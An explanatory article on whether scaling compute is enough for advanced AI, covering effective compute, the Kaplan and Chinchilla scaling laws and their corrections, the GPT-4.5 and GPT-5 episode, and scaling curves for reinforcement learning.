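# Is compute enough for advanced AI, and what would still set developers apart?

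## What does "scaling is all you need" claim?

Scaling, in artificial intelligence, means making models more capable by using more computing power ("compute"), usually along with more data and larger neural networks. "Scaling is all you need" is a slogan for the view that this will be enough to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most intellectual work. Marcus (2025), a long-standing critic of the view, describes it in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* as the idea of reaching AGI "simply by adding more and more data and GPUs" (the chips that do most of the computing).

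If the view is right, a second question is whether anyone who bought enough chips could build the best model, or whether some teams would still do better than others.

### How developers make a large model

A large language model is a neural network, which is in practice a very long chain of multiplications and additions whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers. It starts with pretraining, in which the network receives enormous amounts of text and predicts what comes next at each point, while an algorithm slightly adjusts the numbers to improve the predictions. Researchers call the average prediction error the loss.

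Later stages turn this text predictor into something people can use. *2025 LLM Year in Review* (Karpathy, 2025) lists the standard stages at the start of 2025 as pretraining, then supervised finetuning (imitating example answers), then reinforcement learning from human feedback (adjusting the model towards answers that human raters prefer). During 2025 the laboratories added another major stage, reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, and the training algorithm adjusts it according to how well it did. "Verifiable" means that a program can check the result, as with a maths answer or code that has to pass tests. Using the finished model to produce answers, called inference, also takes compute.

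Developers use training compute to produce a particular model, including the later stages of training. They use experiment compute for trial runs and other research before or alongside that training, and inference compute to generate the model's answers.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) put the final training run's share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 22.6% and 12.3% for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, over roughly the year before their stock market listings. The rest of the spending paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The final run's share of the arithmetic is probably somewhat higher than its share of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often than a big run does.

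Inference also uses a large share of compute. OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between R&D and inference, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. Anthropic leans further towards research, with at most 27% of its compute spending going to serving customers in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

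Developers have also moved compute from one stage to another. Karpathy, quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison, recalls that RL on verifiable rewards offered so much capability per dollar that it "gobbled up the compute that was originally intended for pretraining". Models in 2025 stayed about the same size but had much longer RL runs, so someone who tracked only model size would have wrongly concluded that scaling had stopped.

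### Compute, recipe and effective compute

Compute is measured in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H800 chip can perform at most 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, but no training run reaches that speed, because chips wait for data and for one another. The share of the maximum speed that a run achieves is its utilisation, which Denain and Wu assume is 15% to 35% for pretraining. At 30% utilisation, 10,000 H800s perform about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. At $2 per chip-hour, which is within the price range Denain and Wu use, this costs about $43 million.

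The recipe is everything about a training run except the amount of compute: the network's architecture, the data, the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the network's parameters), the schedule and the later training stages. Two teams can each use 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP and end up with different models because their recipes differ. Researchers measure this difference with the compute multiplier, which is how many times more compute the worse recipe would need to match the better one. Epoch AI, in a newsletter essay on software progress, calls this factor the compute efficiency gain and defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by it.

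If the second team's recipe has a multiplier of 3 relative to the first team's, its run counts as 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute. To match that, the first team would need 30,000 chips for the same 90 days, or its 10,000 chips for about nine months.

The multiplier is a handy measure, but it relies on some assumptions. It is only meaningful relative to a reference recipe, and it may change with the size of the run, since some improvements help more at large scale than at small. It also assumes that the worse recipe would eventually reach the same result, which is close to the central question in the dispute. If the old recipe could never reach some capability, however long it ran, no finite multiplier would describe the improvement that makes that capability possible.

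### Three claims under one slogan

People who say that scale is all you need, and people who deny it, are often talking about different propositions. At least three are in circulation:

- The predictability claim: more compute lowers a model's error by a foreseeable amount.
- The dominance claim: compute explains most of the progress of the best models.
- The sufficiency claim: known methods plus enough compute will reach human-level or greater capability, with no major new idea.

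Evidence for predictability often gets passed off as evidence for sufficiency, so it's worth seeing how far apart they are.

Compute can reduce error predictably without being the main source of progress. Each recipe has its own curve relating compute to error, and most of the progress can come from moving to better curves even if every curve is perfectly regular. Something like this may have happened recently. The newsletter essay from Epoch AI offers a best guess that better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold each year (with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times), and it describes a year in which capabilities improved without much growth in training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* reports that OpenAI had multiplied training compute by around 100 with each whole-numbered GPT generation until GPT-5, which broke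 the pattern. This evidence is compatible with regular scaling curves. It does suggest that compute accounts for less of the progress than the slogan implies, though the tenfold figure is very uncertain.

Compute could dominate AI progress without being sufficient for advanced AI. Even if compute accounted for every gain from 2018 to today, the gains could still run out below human level. In *Will scaling work?*, the podcaster Patel (2023) wrote a debate between two invented characters, a Believer and a Skeptic. The Skeptic remarks that no amount of jet fuel will get an airplane to the moon. More fuel does take the plane further, and for a long stretch fuel may be the only thing that limits it.

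Predictable scaling also doesn't show that scale is sufficient, because scaling curves predict error at guessing text. *larger language models may disappoint you*, a forum post from the GPT-3 period, sets out the enthusiast's argument with "Loss scaling will continue" as its first step, but predicts that larger models will not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. That forecast is dated, but the enthusiast's argument still needs a step that the curve doesn't supply, connecting lower loss to the abilities people care about.

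The sufficiency claim also has two vague words in it, "enough" and "major". Some algorithms would solve intelligence in theory, given a computer larger than the universe, so the claim only has content if "enough" compute means an amount that someone could plausibly buy. It is also unclear what counts as a "major" new idea. Karpathy lists RL on verifiable rewards among the year's "paradigm changes", but one could equally call it an old technique that became worthwhile once pretrained models were good enough to get some answers right. Two people who agree on everything that happened in 2025 can therefore disagree on whether the sufficiency claim still holds.

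### Where the idea comes from

The usual starting point is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton. Sutton looks back over 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods which exploit computation beat methods that build in human knowledge, "and by a large margin". Chess programs that won by massive search disappointed the researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same happened in Go about twenty years later, once researchers combined search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical models overtook systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge.

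Sutton comes close to the slogan in "The Bitter Lesson" when he writes that "the only thing that matters in the long run is the leveraging of computation", but leveraging computation requires suitable methods. He thinks search and learning are the two that can absorb arbitrary amounts of compute, and researchers had to invent the particular forms that did so. On speech recognition, he writes that massive computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use". Even in his computer vision example, the winning networks keep some designed structure, since they use convolution, which applies the same small filter across a whole image. The essay gives a reason to prefer some methods over others, but not to think that the current ones are good enough. Sutton's later scepticism about language models is consistent with this.

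The claim that something like the current recipe might be good enough came a year later, just after OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model 117 times larger than its predecessor GPT-2 and built on much the same design. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen (2020) took GPT-3's success as support for what he called the strong scaling hypothesis, that "once we find a scalable architecture", we can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the data. Branwen thought researchers had already met this condition with self-attention (the central mechanism of the transformer, GPT-3's architecture) and with convolutions, so the remaining work was mostly scaling. He contrasted this with a weak version, which he attributed to the laboratory DeepMind, in which compute is vital but researchers still have to find the right algorithms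 piece by piece.

Branwen also acknowledged that he could not predict a model's abilities from its loss. He extrapolated the curve to a model with about a thousand times GPT-3's compute and got a loss of 1.24, compared with 1.73 for GPT-3. He wrote "I don't know" about what such a model could do, and he knew of nobody who did. Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he judged that the hypothesis "holds up".

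The most emphatic statement came from Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, on 14 May 2022. He was a senior author of *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022), which presented Gato, a single network that could do hundreds of tasks, from controlling a robot arm to writing poetry. When a journalist wrote that Gato was no step towards AGI, de Freitas replied on Twitter, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" The rest of his thread, reproduced in The Next Web's *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI*, is much milder. He wrote that models must become bigger, but also safer, more compute-efficient and faster at sampling, with smarter memory, more modalities and "INNOVATIVE DATA", and that these problems need research. When Marcus quoted the thread in 2025, he ended the list at "compute efficient", leaving out the items that seem least like buying chips, although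 in 2022 he had granted that de Freitas knew size alone would not be enough. De Freitas did reject the need for "philosophy about symbols", that is, for a different theory of thinking. His position is the sufficiency claim with "known methods" interpreted broadly.

By the end of 2023 both sides of the argument were well developed, and Patel's dialogue is still a convenient summary of them. His Believer argues that scaling has predictable results, since benchmark performance had risen consistently over eight orders of magnitude of compute, and OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. The Skeptic replies that an AI able to write a scientific paper might take 10^35 FLOP, which would require about 100,000 times more data than seemed to exist, and that nobody had shown RL could raise a model's underlying abilities. The objection about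 RL has held up least well, because two years later Karpathy credited most of that year's progress to RL on verifiable rewards, although it is still debatable whether RL creates abilities or draws out latent ones.

Patel gave a 70% chance that "scaling + algorithmic progress + hardware advances" would reach AGI by 2040, and a 30% chance that the Skeptic was right. Because the 70% assumes algorithmic progress as well as scaling, it is a weaker claim than "scaling is all you need", though people sometimes read it as confidence in scaling alone.

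### What "plentiful compute" could mean

A developer has plentiful compute when more of it would no longer change what the developer can usefully do. No leading developer seems to have reached that point. Anthropic said in a filing quoted by Tom's Hardware that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment". Compute is also unevenly distributed. Epoch AI estimates, with wide error bars, that at the end of 2025 OpenAI could use computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Anthropic 1.2 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million.

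"If compute became plentiful" can mean that one developer stops being short of it while its rivals stay short, or that all of them stop being short. Which of two teams builds the better model can depend on which case holds. Suppose Team A has the ordinary recipe and Team B has one with a multiplier of 4. If A trains with 10^27 FLOP and B with only 10^26, A has 2.5 times as much effective compute and builds the better model. If both train with 10^27, B is ahead by a factor of 4, though neither team's skill has changed. B's lead would be larger still if its multiplier grew with scale.

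The arithmetic above concerns training compute and holds the recipes fixed. But a team with ample compute for experiments can run more trials and might find a better recipe that way. If so, A could gain part of B's advantage by buying more such compute.

Taken literally, the slogan implies that teams with equal compute build equally good models, but its own defenders haven't believed this. Patel's Skeptic points out that Google's Gemini Ultra used almost five times the compute of GPT-4, by outside estimates, and scored about the same on standard benchmarks. He takes this as a sign of a plateau. The Believer answers that Google had not caught up with OpenAI's algorithms, which defends scaling but concedes that algorithms matter too. Branwen similarly wrote in 2020 that Google's laboratories had the hardware, budgets and people to build GPT-3 first but lacked the "vision". He was guessing at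 other people's motives from the outside, and the Gemini comparison depends on estimates because Google never published the model's compute.

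## What do scaling laws predict, and what do they assume?

The predictability claim rests on scaling laws. To get one, researchers train many models of different sizes, fit a curve to the results, and extend the curve to a run that nobody has paid for yet. The best-known law comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models to find out how a developer should divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger network and more text. Their law is:

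L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss per token (a word or part of a word). A loss of 2 means that the model gives the token that actually comes next a probability of about 14%, on a geometric average.
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network.
- D is the number of tokens the network sees during training.
- E is the error that no amount of scale removes. Several words could follow "She put the book on the", and even a perfect predictor couldn't know which one the writer chose.
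- A/N^a is the extra error that comes from the network's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra error that comes from limited text. The constants A and B set how large these errors are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink.

The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. With these values, doubling the parameters cuts the size error by 21%, and doubling the text cuts the data error by 18%. The blog post *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) compares parameters and text to a telescope's aperture and exposure time, since increasing either brings out finer detail.

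A second formula, C = 6ND, relates training compute (C) to the number of parameters (N) and the number of tokens of training text (D). For each token, the network does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes twice as many operations, for a total of six. Hoffmann and colleagues checked this approximation against an exact count for six model sizes and found it within 10%. Under this formula, a developer with a fixed compute budget can enlarge the network only by training it on less text.

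### Gopher and Chinchilla

DeepMind had already trained a model called Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The new law implied that Gopher was far too big for its compute, and that the best model would have had 40 to 70 billion parameters. To test this, the researchers trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The published constants give the following predictions:

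| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Error that scale can't remove (E) | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Error from limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Error from limited text | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted loss (L) | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Most of Gopher's avoidable error came from training on too little text. Chinchilla's smaller network added 0.03 to the loss, but its extra text took off 0.09. A bigger network wouldn't have removed the error caused by limited data. The formula predicts a loss of at least 1.94 for a network of any size trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens, which is about the loss Chinchilla reached.

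Chinchilla was clearly the better model, even though the difference was only 0.05. It scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and 65.1% against 54.4% on BIG-bench, a collection of 62 varied tasks. It also cost much less to run.

The test was imperfect because Chinchilla also had a newer optimiser, a slightly different way of splitting text into tokens, and a more precise stored copy of its parameters. In a trial with a 680-million-parameter model, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the optimiser and precision changes clearly helped on their own, so some of Chinchilla's advantage did not come from N or D. The test also relied on the only two comparable runs at Chinchilla's scale.

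### A law for one recipe

The split between parameters and training text is part of the training recipe. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with the same compute by changing this split, and the gain counts as algorithmic progress because it required no extra chips. The law describes this choice well, but not the other parts of the recipe, which Hoffmann and colleagues kept nearly the same across the runs they fitted. A different architecture, a cleaner dataset or a better optimiser could change any of the law's constants. Because these factors barely varied between runs, the smoothness of scaling curves isn't evidence that they hardly matter, though people sometimes cite it as such.

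Hoffmann and colleagues also treated the constants as open to improvement. Theory for simpler cases suggests exponents of about one half, well above the values they measured, and they urged researchers to look for training methods that raise the exponents. Such a method would be a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its compute multiplier grows with training compute.

The best evidence that design matters little comes from an older scaling law. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss depended strongly on scale and "very weakly" on the network's shape, such as its depth relative to its width. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. This finding covers the proportions of a transformer, not every possible design. Even a "very weak" effect can matter more than it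 sounds, because loss falls so slowly on their curve that a 3% reduction takes about 1.8 times the compute.

### Why the first law favoured bigger models

Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers on how to divide additional compute between model size and training text, and their advice differs from that of Hoffmann and colleagues. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the amount of text only as compute to the power 0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer following them would make the model about 5.5 times bigger and use 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues put both exponents near 0.5, so model size and text would each grow about 3.2 times. With a thousand times the compute, the model would be 155 times bigger under the first rule and only 32 times bigger under the second.

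Developers mostly followed the first rule. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, while MT-NLG had 530 billion parameters and trained on only 270 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the first rule with their own by training one model of each recommended size, using 10^21 FLOP for each. Their 2.8-billion-parameter model outperformed the 4.7-billion-parameter model that the first rule recommended.

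Hoffmann and colleagues attributed Kaplan and colleagues' figure of 0.73 to the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the parameters is. Developers normally lower it over the course of a run, and the model needs this to reach its best loss. Kaplan and colleagues gave nearly all their models the same schedule, which lasted 250,000 steps, or about 131 billion tokens. A loss measured early in such a run is worse than the loss of a run planned to end there, so short runs looked less useful than they were. This distorts the results for small budgets most, because their best runs are short. The analysis therefore assigned too much text to small budgets, which made the need for text seem to grow slowly as budgets rose.

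*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes much of the gap to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. A language model begins with a table that turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Kaplan and colleagues left the embeddings out of their count because the curves looked cleaner without them. This makes little difference in a large model, but embeddings make up most of a small one. By their own formulas, a two-layer model near the bottom of their range has about 0.4 million counted parameters and 6.6 million uncounted ones. A model of GPT-2's shape has 1.47 billion counted and 0.08 billion uncounted. Between these two models, the counted size grows about 3,750-fold while the full size grows only about 220-fold, so the best model size seems to rise faster with compute than it does. Kaplan and colleagues also left the embeddings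 out of their compute count, but that offsets only part of the distortion. Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla study at a similarly small scale, counting the same way, and got exponents close to Kaplan's.

The argument resumed in the summer of 2026. In June, the AI researcher Lilian Weng published a long review, *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026). According to a sensational Chinese press report, 新智元's *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*, Weng presents the difference in counting as the mainstream explanation. In July, Diogo Almeida, who worked on optimising language models at OpenAI when the first law appeared, wrote in a blog post, "Scaling Laws, Honestly", that a bug had made the law wrong.

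According to 新智元, the bug has three parts. Every model was trained on about 130 billion tokens, which was too few for the large ones. The learning rate fell to zero at the end of each run, so the loss curves flattened and the models looked as though they had nothing more to learn. The paper's claim that its results were "largely independent of learning rate schedule" was roughly true within that token limit, but not for the unlimited data the law was supposed to describe. Almeida admits he didn't spot the problem at the time either. Sander Dieleman, a researcher at DeepMind, commented that the mistake had probably led the industry to waste a great deal of compute on oversized, undertrained models.

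"Bug" seems a strong word for a design choice that the paper disclosed, and Hoffmann and colleagues largely described the mechanism in 2022. Pearce and Song's simulation also counts against the schedule being the main cause, since differences in counting and scale were enough to bring the exponents close to Kaplan's. The schedule may well have added to the discrepancy. The press report's headline exaggerates the damage by claiming that all the compute was wasted, since Gopher's predicted loss was only 0.05 higher than Chinchilla's.

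The first law also fitted its data very well, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude, yet its recommendations were poor. I think this is awkward for the claim of predictability.

### An error in the Chinchilla fit

The second law also needed correcting. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the best split in three ways, two based more or less directly on the training results and the third derived from the fitted formula. For a 67-billion-parameter model, the first two broadly agreed, giving 1.5 and 1.7 trillion training tokens, but the formula gave 4.1 trillion. The disagreement grew with model size, and at 10 trillion parameters the three estimates were 216, 292 and 1,426 trillion tokens.

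In *Chinchilla scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) repeated the third estimate and found problems with it. Their new constants fit the data better and agree with the other two methods. According to 新智元, the original fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up. The Chinchilla team publicly acknowledged the mistake.

The correction strengthened the practical advice, which people usually shorten to 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) adds that the parameter counts in the original paper were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but that the key results hold anyway. However, the losses of 1.99 and 1.94 and the floor of 1.69 come from the faulty fit, so they illustrate how the formula works and shouldn't be taken as precise.

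Developers now often deliberately ignore the 20-to-1 ratio. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio only gives the lowest training loss for a fixed training budget. A company that expects to serve a model to millions of people also pays for inference, and a smaller model is cheaper to run. It can therefore make sense to train a small model on far more text than the ratio implies, even if the loss is somewhat higher than the same training compute could achieve.

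### The price of each improvement

Under the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, each halving of the avoidable error (the part of the loss above E) takes about 90 times as much compute, assuming the best split between model size and training data at every budget. For a developer whose last run cost $43 million, like the 90-day run on 10,000 H800s, a run that halved the avoidable error would cost about $4 billion, and one that halved it again would cost more than $350 billion.

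Kaplan's curve looks even worse by this measure, since halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. The central point of Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) is that people credit the scaling laws with the rapid progress of recent years, but the laws show very poor returns. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, replies in effect that the laws are useful because they make progress predictable despite those returns. Lu reads the compute in the formula as "logical compute", an abstract amount of work that doesn't depend on how chips and software carry it out. On this reading, cheaper chips and better software can lower the cost of that work without changing the curve.

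It is also unclear how much a small drop in loss is worth. The Interconnects newsletter essay *metaphors for what scaling may solve* grants that developers need much more infrastructure for ever smaller changes in loss, but suggests that these changes may be disproportionately valuable. Chinchilla's results fit this, with a gain of over seven points on MMLU for a 3% drop in predicted loss.

The two laws also diverge when extended far enough. The forum post *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* points out that Kaplan's law has no floor on loss, while Chinchilla's has a large one. At 10^23 FLOP, Kaplan's curve gives a loss of 1.87 and Chinchilla's about 2.0. At 10^30 FLOP, they give 0.83 and 1.72. The absolute values aren't strictly comparable, because the two teams used different text and split it into tokens differently, but the curves clearly have different shapes. Branwen's extrapolation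 to a loss of 1.24 followed a curve without a floor. Kaplan and colleagues knew that their curve had to flatten eventually, but they saw no sign of it in their data.

### Running out of new text

If model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, each hundredfold increase in compute requires about ten times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with a trillion parameters should train on about 21 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters on about 216 trillion. The 10^35 FLOP that Patel's Skeptic imagined would require roughly 6 × 10^17 tokens, which is why the Skeptic's data shortage is so large.

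A developer who runs short of new text can train on the same text again, but the law doesn't cover this case. The training runs behind it used less than one full pass through the data, so D stands for text the model hasn't seen. A second pass uses as much compute as the first but teaches the model less. The lecture notes *Scaling Laws* report a study by Muennighoff and colleagues which found that the returns fall predictably as training reuses tokens. Modest repetition needn't be harmful. Kaplan's standard run of 131 billion tokens went through a dataset of 23 billion nearly six times, and the researchers saw no overfitting (memorising the training text at the expense of new text), except possibly in their largest models.

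D also counts every token equally, whether from a textbook or spam. Hoffmann and colleagues speculated that larger datasets would help only if their quality stayed high. Once good text is scarce, a developer with plenty of chips still has to find, filter or produce more of it, and the formula doesn't show how.

### Does lower loss mean better performance?

To predict the abilities people care about, developers need a second curve that relates loss to performance on a task. In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) were optimistic that such curves work. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined that study's 46 tasks one by one in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. Performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the other 28, it got worse, rose and fell, jumped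 suddenly, showed no trend, or was too noisy to classify.

The text researchers use to measure loss can also change the answer. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two datasets, C4 and RedPajama, by measuring their loss on two sets of text kept aside for testing. For the same models and the same question-answering task, CoQA, RedPajama looked better when loss was measured on ordinary web text, but C4 looked better when it was measured on computer code.

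The 39% figure is tentative because Lourie and colleagues relied on two existing sets of models, and they say that better measurement might remove some of the irregularity. Some trends may also be missing because the range of models was too narrow. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, one set of models showed no trend, but a trend appeared in the other set, which covered a wider range of losses. The models in the first set had at most a billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. However, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), reviewing later work, concludes that carefully chosen measures of performance reduce the number of irregular cases but don't eliminate them.

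Improvement can also be uneven across subjects. Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects but did worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. Training after pretraining also changes task performance. Neither law describes this later training, so reinforcement learning needs its own scaling curves.

*Small-Scale Experiments* reports that Mayilvahanan and colleagues showed in 2025 that models with the same pretraining loss have matching capabilities if their pretraining data is the same, even if their size, architecture or training settings differ. Loss is therefore a good guide for a team comparing its own models on one dataset, but a poor way to compare models from different developers, who almost always train on different data. Those models have to be tested on the tasks themselves.

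## Has added compute kept producing more capable models?

Scaling laws had led developers to expect that a larger training run would have a lower loss and, less reliably, produce a more useful model. They could test this in the few years after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. By the end of 2024, one of OpenAI's founders was predicting that this way of making progress would end.

Ilya Sutskever co-authored AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom, and was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024. In December 2024, he told the NeurIPS conference that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", as quoted in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*. He argued that chips, algorithms and clusters keep improving, but text is in short supply because there is only one internet. The Decoder reports that he compared the internet's contents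 to fossil fuel.

This agrees with the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, in which a fixed amount of text leaves some error that a larger network cannot remove. Sutskever also thought existing data could still take AI further, according to a press report reposted on Low's blog (2024). His forecast was therefore compatible with several more years of gains from pretraining.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

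GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, tested what a much bigger pretraining run would achieve. Its builders were "aiming for another 10x jump" in compute, though how much they used is disputed. Lockwood's notes, *GPT 4.5*, quote OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, explaining that no single cluster had enough chips, so the team had to train across several. Customers paid $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, which was 15 and 10 times the price of the earlier GPT-4o.

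Many people found the result disappointing for that price. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes that OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from its rival Anthropic. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, he calls this "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view. He is guessing at that view from outside the company, but the press was already declaring that scaling had stopped working.

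A model can disappoint its buyers and still perform as well as the scaling curve predicted. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow tested this with Meta's Llama 3 models. Meta released eight text-only versions within eight months, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, so the training recipe probably changed little between them. tmychow used the relationship between their pretraining compute and benchmark scores to predict how a model with ten times GPT-4's compute would score. GPT-4.5 scored about as well as predicted, or better.

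This is decent evidence that pretraining was still working, but the line comes from Meta's recipe and relies on the disputed tenfold figure. OpenAI also had two years after GPT-4 to improve its own recipe, which should have lifted GPT-4.5 well above a line that holds the recipe fixed.

Expectations were probably too high as well. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, each of OpenAI's earlier hundredfold increases in compute should have roughly halved the avoidable error, while a tenfold increase removes only about 30% of it.

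GPT-5 followed in August 2025. According to Transformer, continuing the hundredfold pattern would have required about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining, but Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI having found that it could add compute more cheaply in post-training, meaning all the stages after pretraining. Developers had typically spent about a hundred times more on pretraining than on post-training. Around September 2024, new techniques made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. If pretraining costs $200 million and post-training $2 million, tripling pretraining compute costs another $400 million, while tripling post-training compute costs only another $4 million.

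Epoch AI also estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance, so the $200 million of pretraining in the example could shrink to $20 million. The dollar figures are round numbers for illustration, and the tenfold estimate is based on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time, the training tasks and the compute for experiments, and was under competitive pressure to release something. OpenAI's total spending on R&D compute still rose, from roughly $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall.

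Some other developers' best models, like OpenAI's, were no longer their biggest. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, while the compute of the largest runs grew about fivefold a year, or about 56-fold in total. Some of these largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform competitors' best models. The size of a training run therefore became a poor guide to which model was best, though this doesn't contradict scaling laws, which hold the training recipe fixed.

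### How reasoning models use compute

The new techniques produced what developers call reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024.

Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked automatically. Over many rounds, the models learn to try an approach, check it, and start again when it fails.

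Developers can therefore use additional compute for more RL, with more attempts at more problems. They can also let the model think longer at inference, where an answer with a hundred times as many tokens takes roughly a hundred times as much compute. Running several copies of the model on one problem at once also uses more compute, but doesn't make the user wait as long.

RL initially used little compute. One early reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, used 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining. OpenAI increased its RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and its successor, o3. Both figures come from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), which examines whether RL, like pretraining, has predictable scaling curves.

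### RL has curves with ceilings

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the question (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 maths problems. They kept 1,000 of the problems out of training, and every 100 steps they had the model attempt each of these 16 times. They then fitted the average success rate to an S-shaped curve, given here with different letters:

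R = S + (T − S) / (1 + (M/C)^k)

- R is the success rate after the model has trained with RL compute C.
- S is the success rate at the start.
- T is the ceiling, the rate that the model approaches with unlimited RL compute.
- M is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain.
- k sets how steeply the curve rises.

With k = 2, about the value Khatri and colleagues fitted for their best recipe, the model achieves 50% of the possible gain at M, 80% at twice M and 94% at four times M. Beyond that, more RL adds very little unless the developer can raise the ceiling.

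Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and extended it to 100,000, and the model's results stayed close to the line. This also worked for a much larger model, Llama 4 Scout, when they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 45,000.

However, these forecasts extend only two or three times beyond the fitted data, while some of Kaplan's pretraining trends spanned seven orders of magnitude. The longest run was also tiny by commercial standards, since a cluster of 100,000 similar chips would finish it in an hour.

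The ceilings differed between recipes. Developers use one set of software to generate the model's attempts and another to train on them, which creates a small numerical mismatch. When Khatri and colleagues addressed this by computing the network's last layer more precisely, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. On those curves, a team without the fix could never reach a success rate of 0.58, however much compute it used for RL, so the advantage can't be expressed as a finite compute multiplier.

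A short trial can also make the wrong recipe look better. Training on smaller batches of problems gave better results at first, but performance levelled off lower. Limiting the model to 14,000 tokens per attempt gave faster early progress than allowing 32,000, but worse results later. Many other popular adjustments changed only how fast the model approached its performance ceiling. How predictable the results were also depended on the recipe, as some settings that Khatri and colleagues tried became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours.

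The ceilings are less fixed than the formula suggests. When Khatri and colleagues removed single components from their finished recipe, including the precision fix, most versions still reached about the same ceiling, so good components can partly substitute for one another. A larger model, Scout, also had a higher ceiling. It surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute, which suggests that pretraining a bigger model makes later RL more productive.

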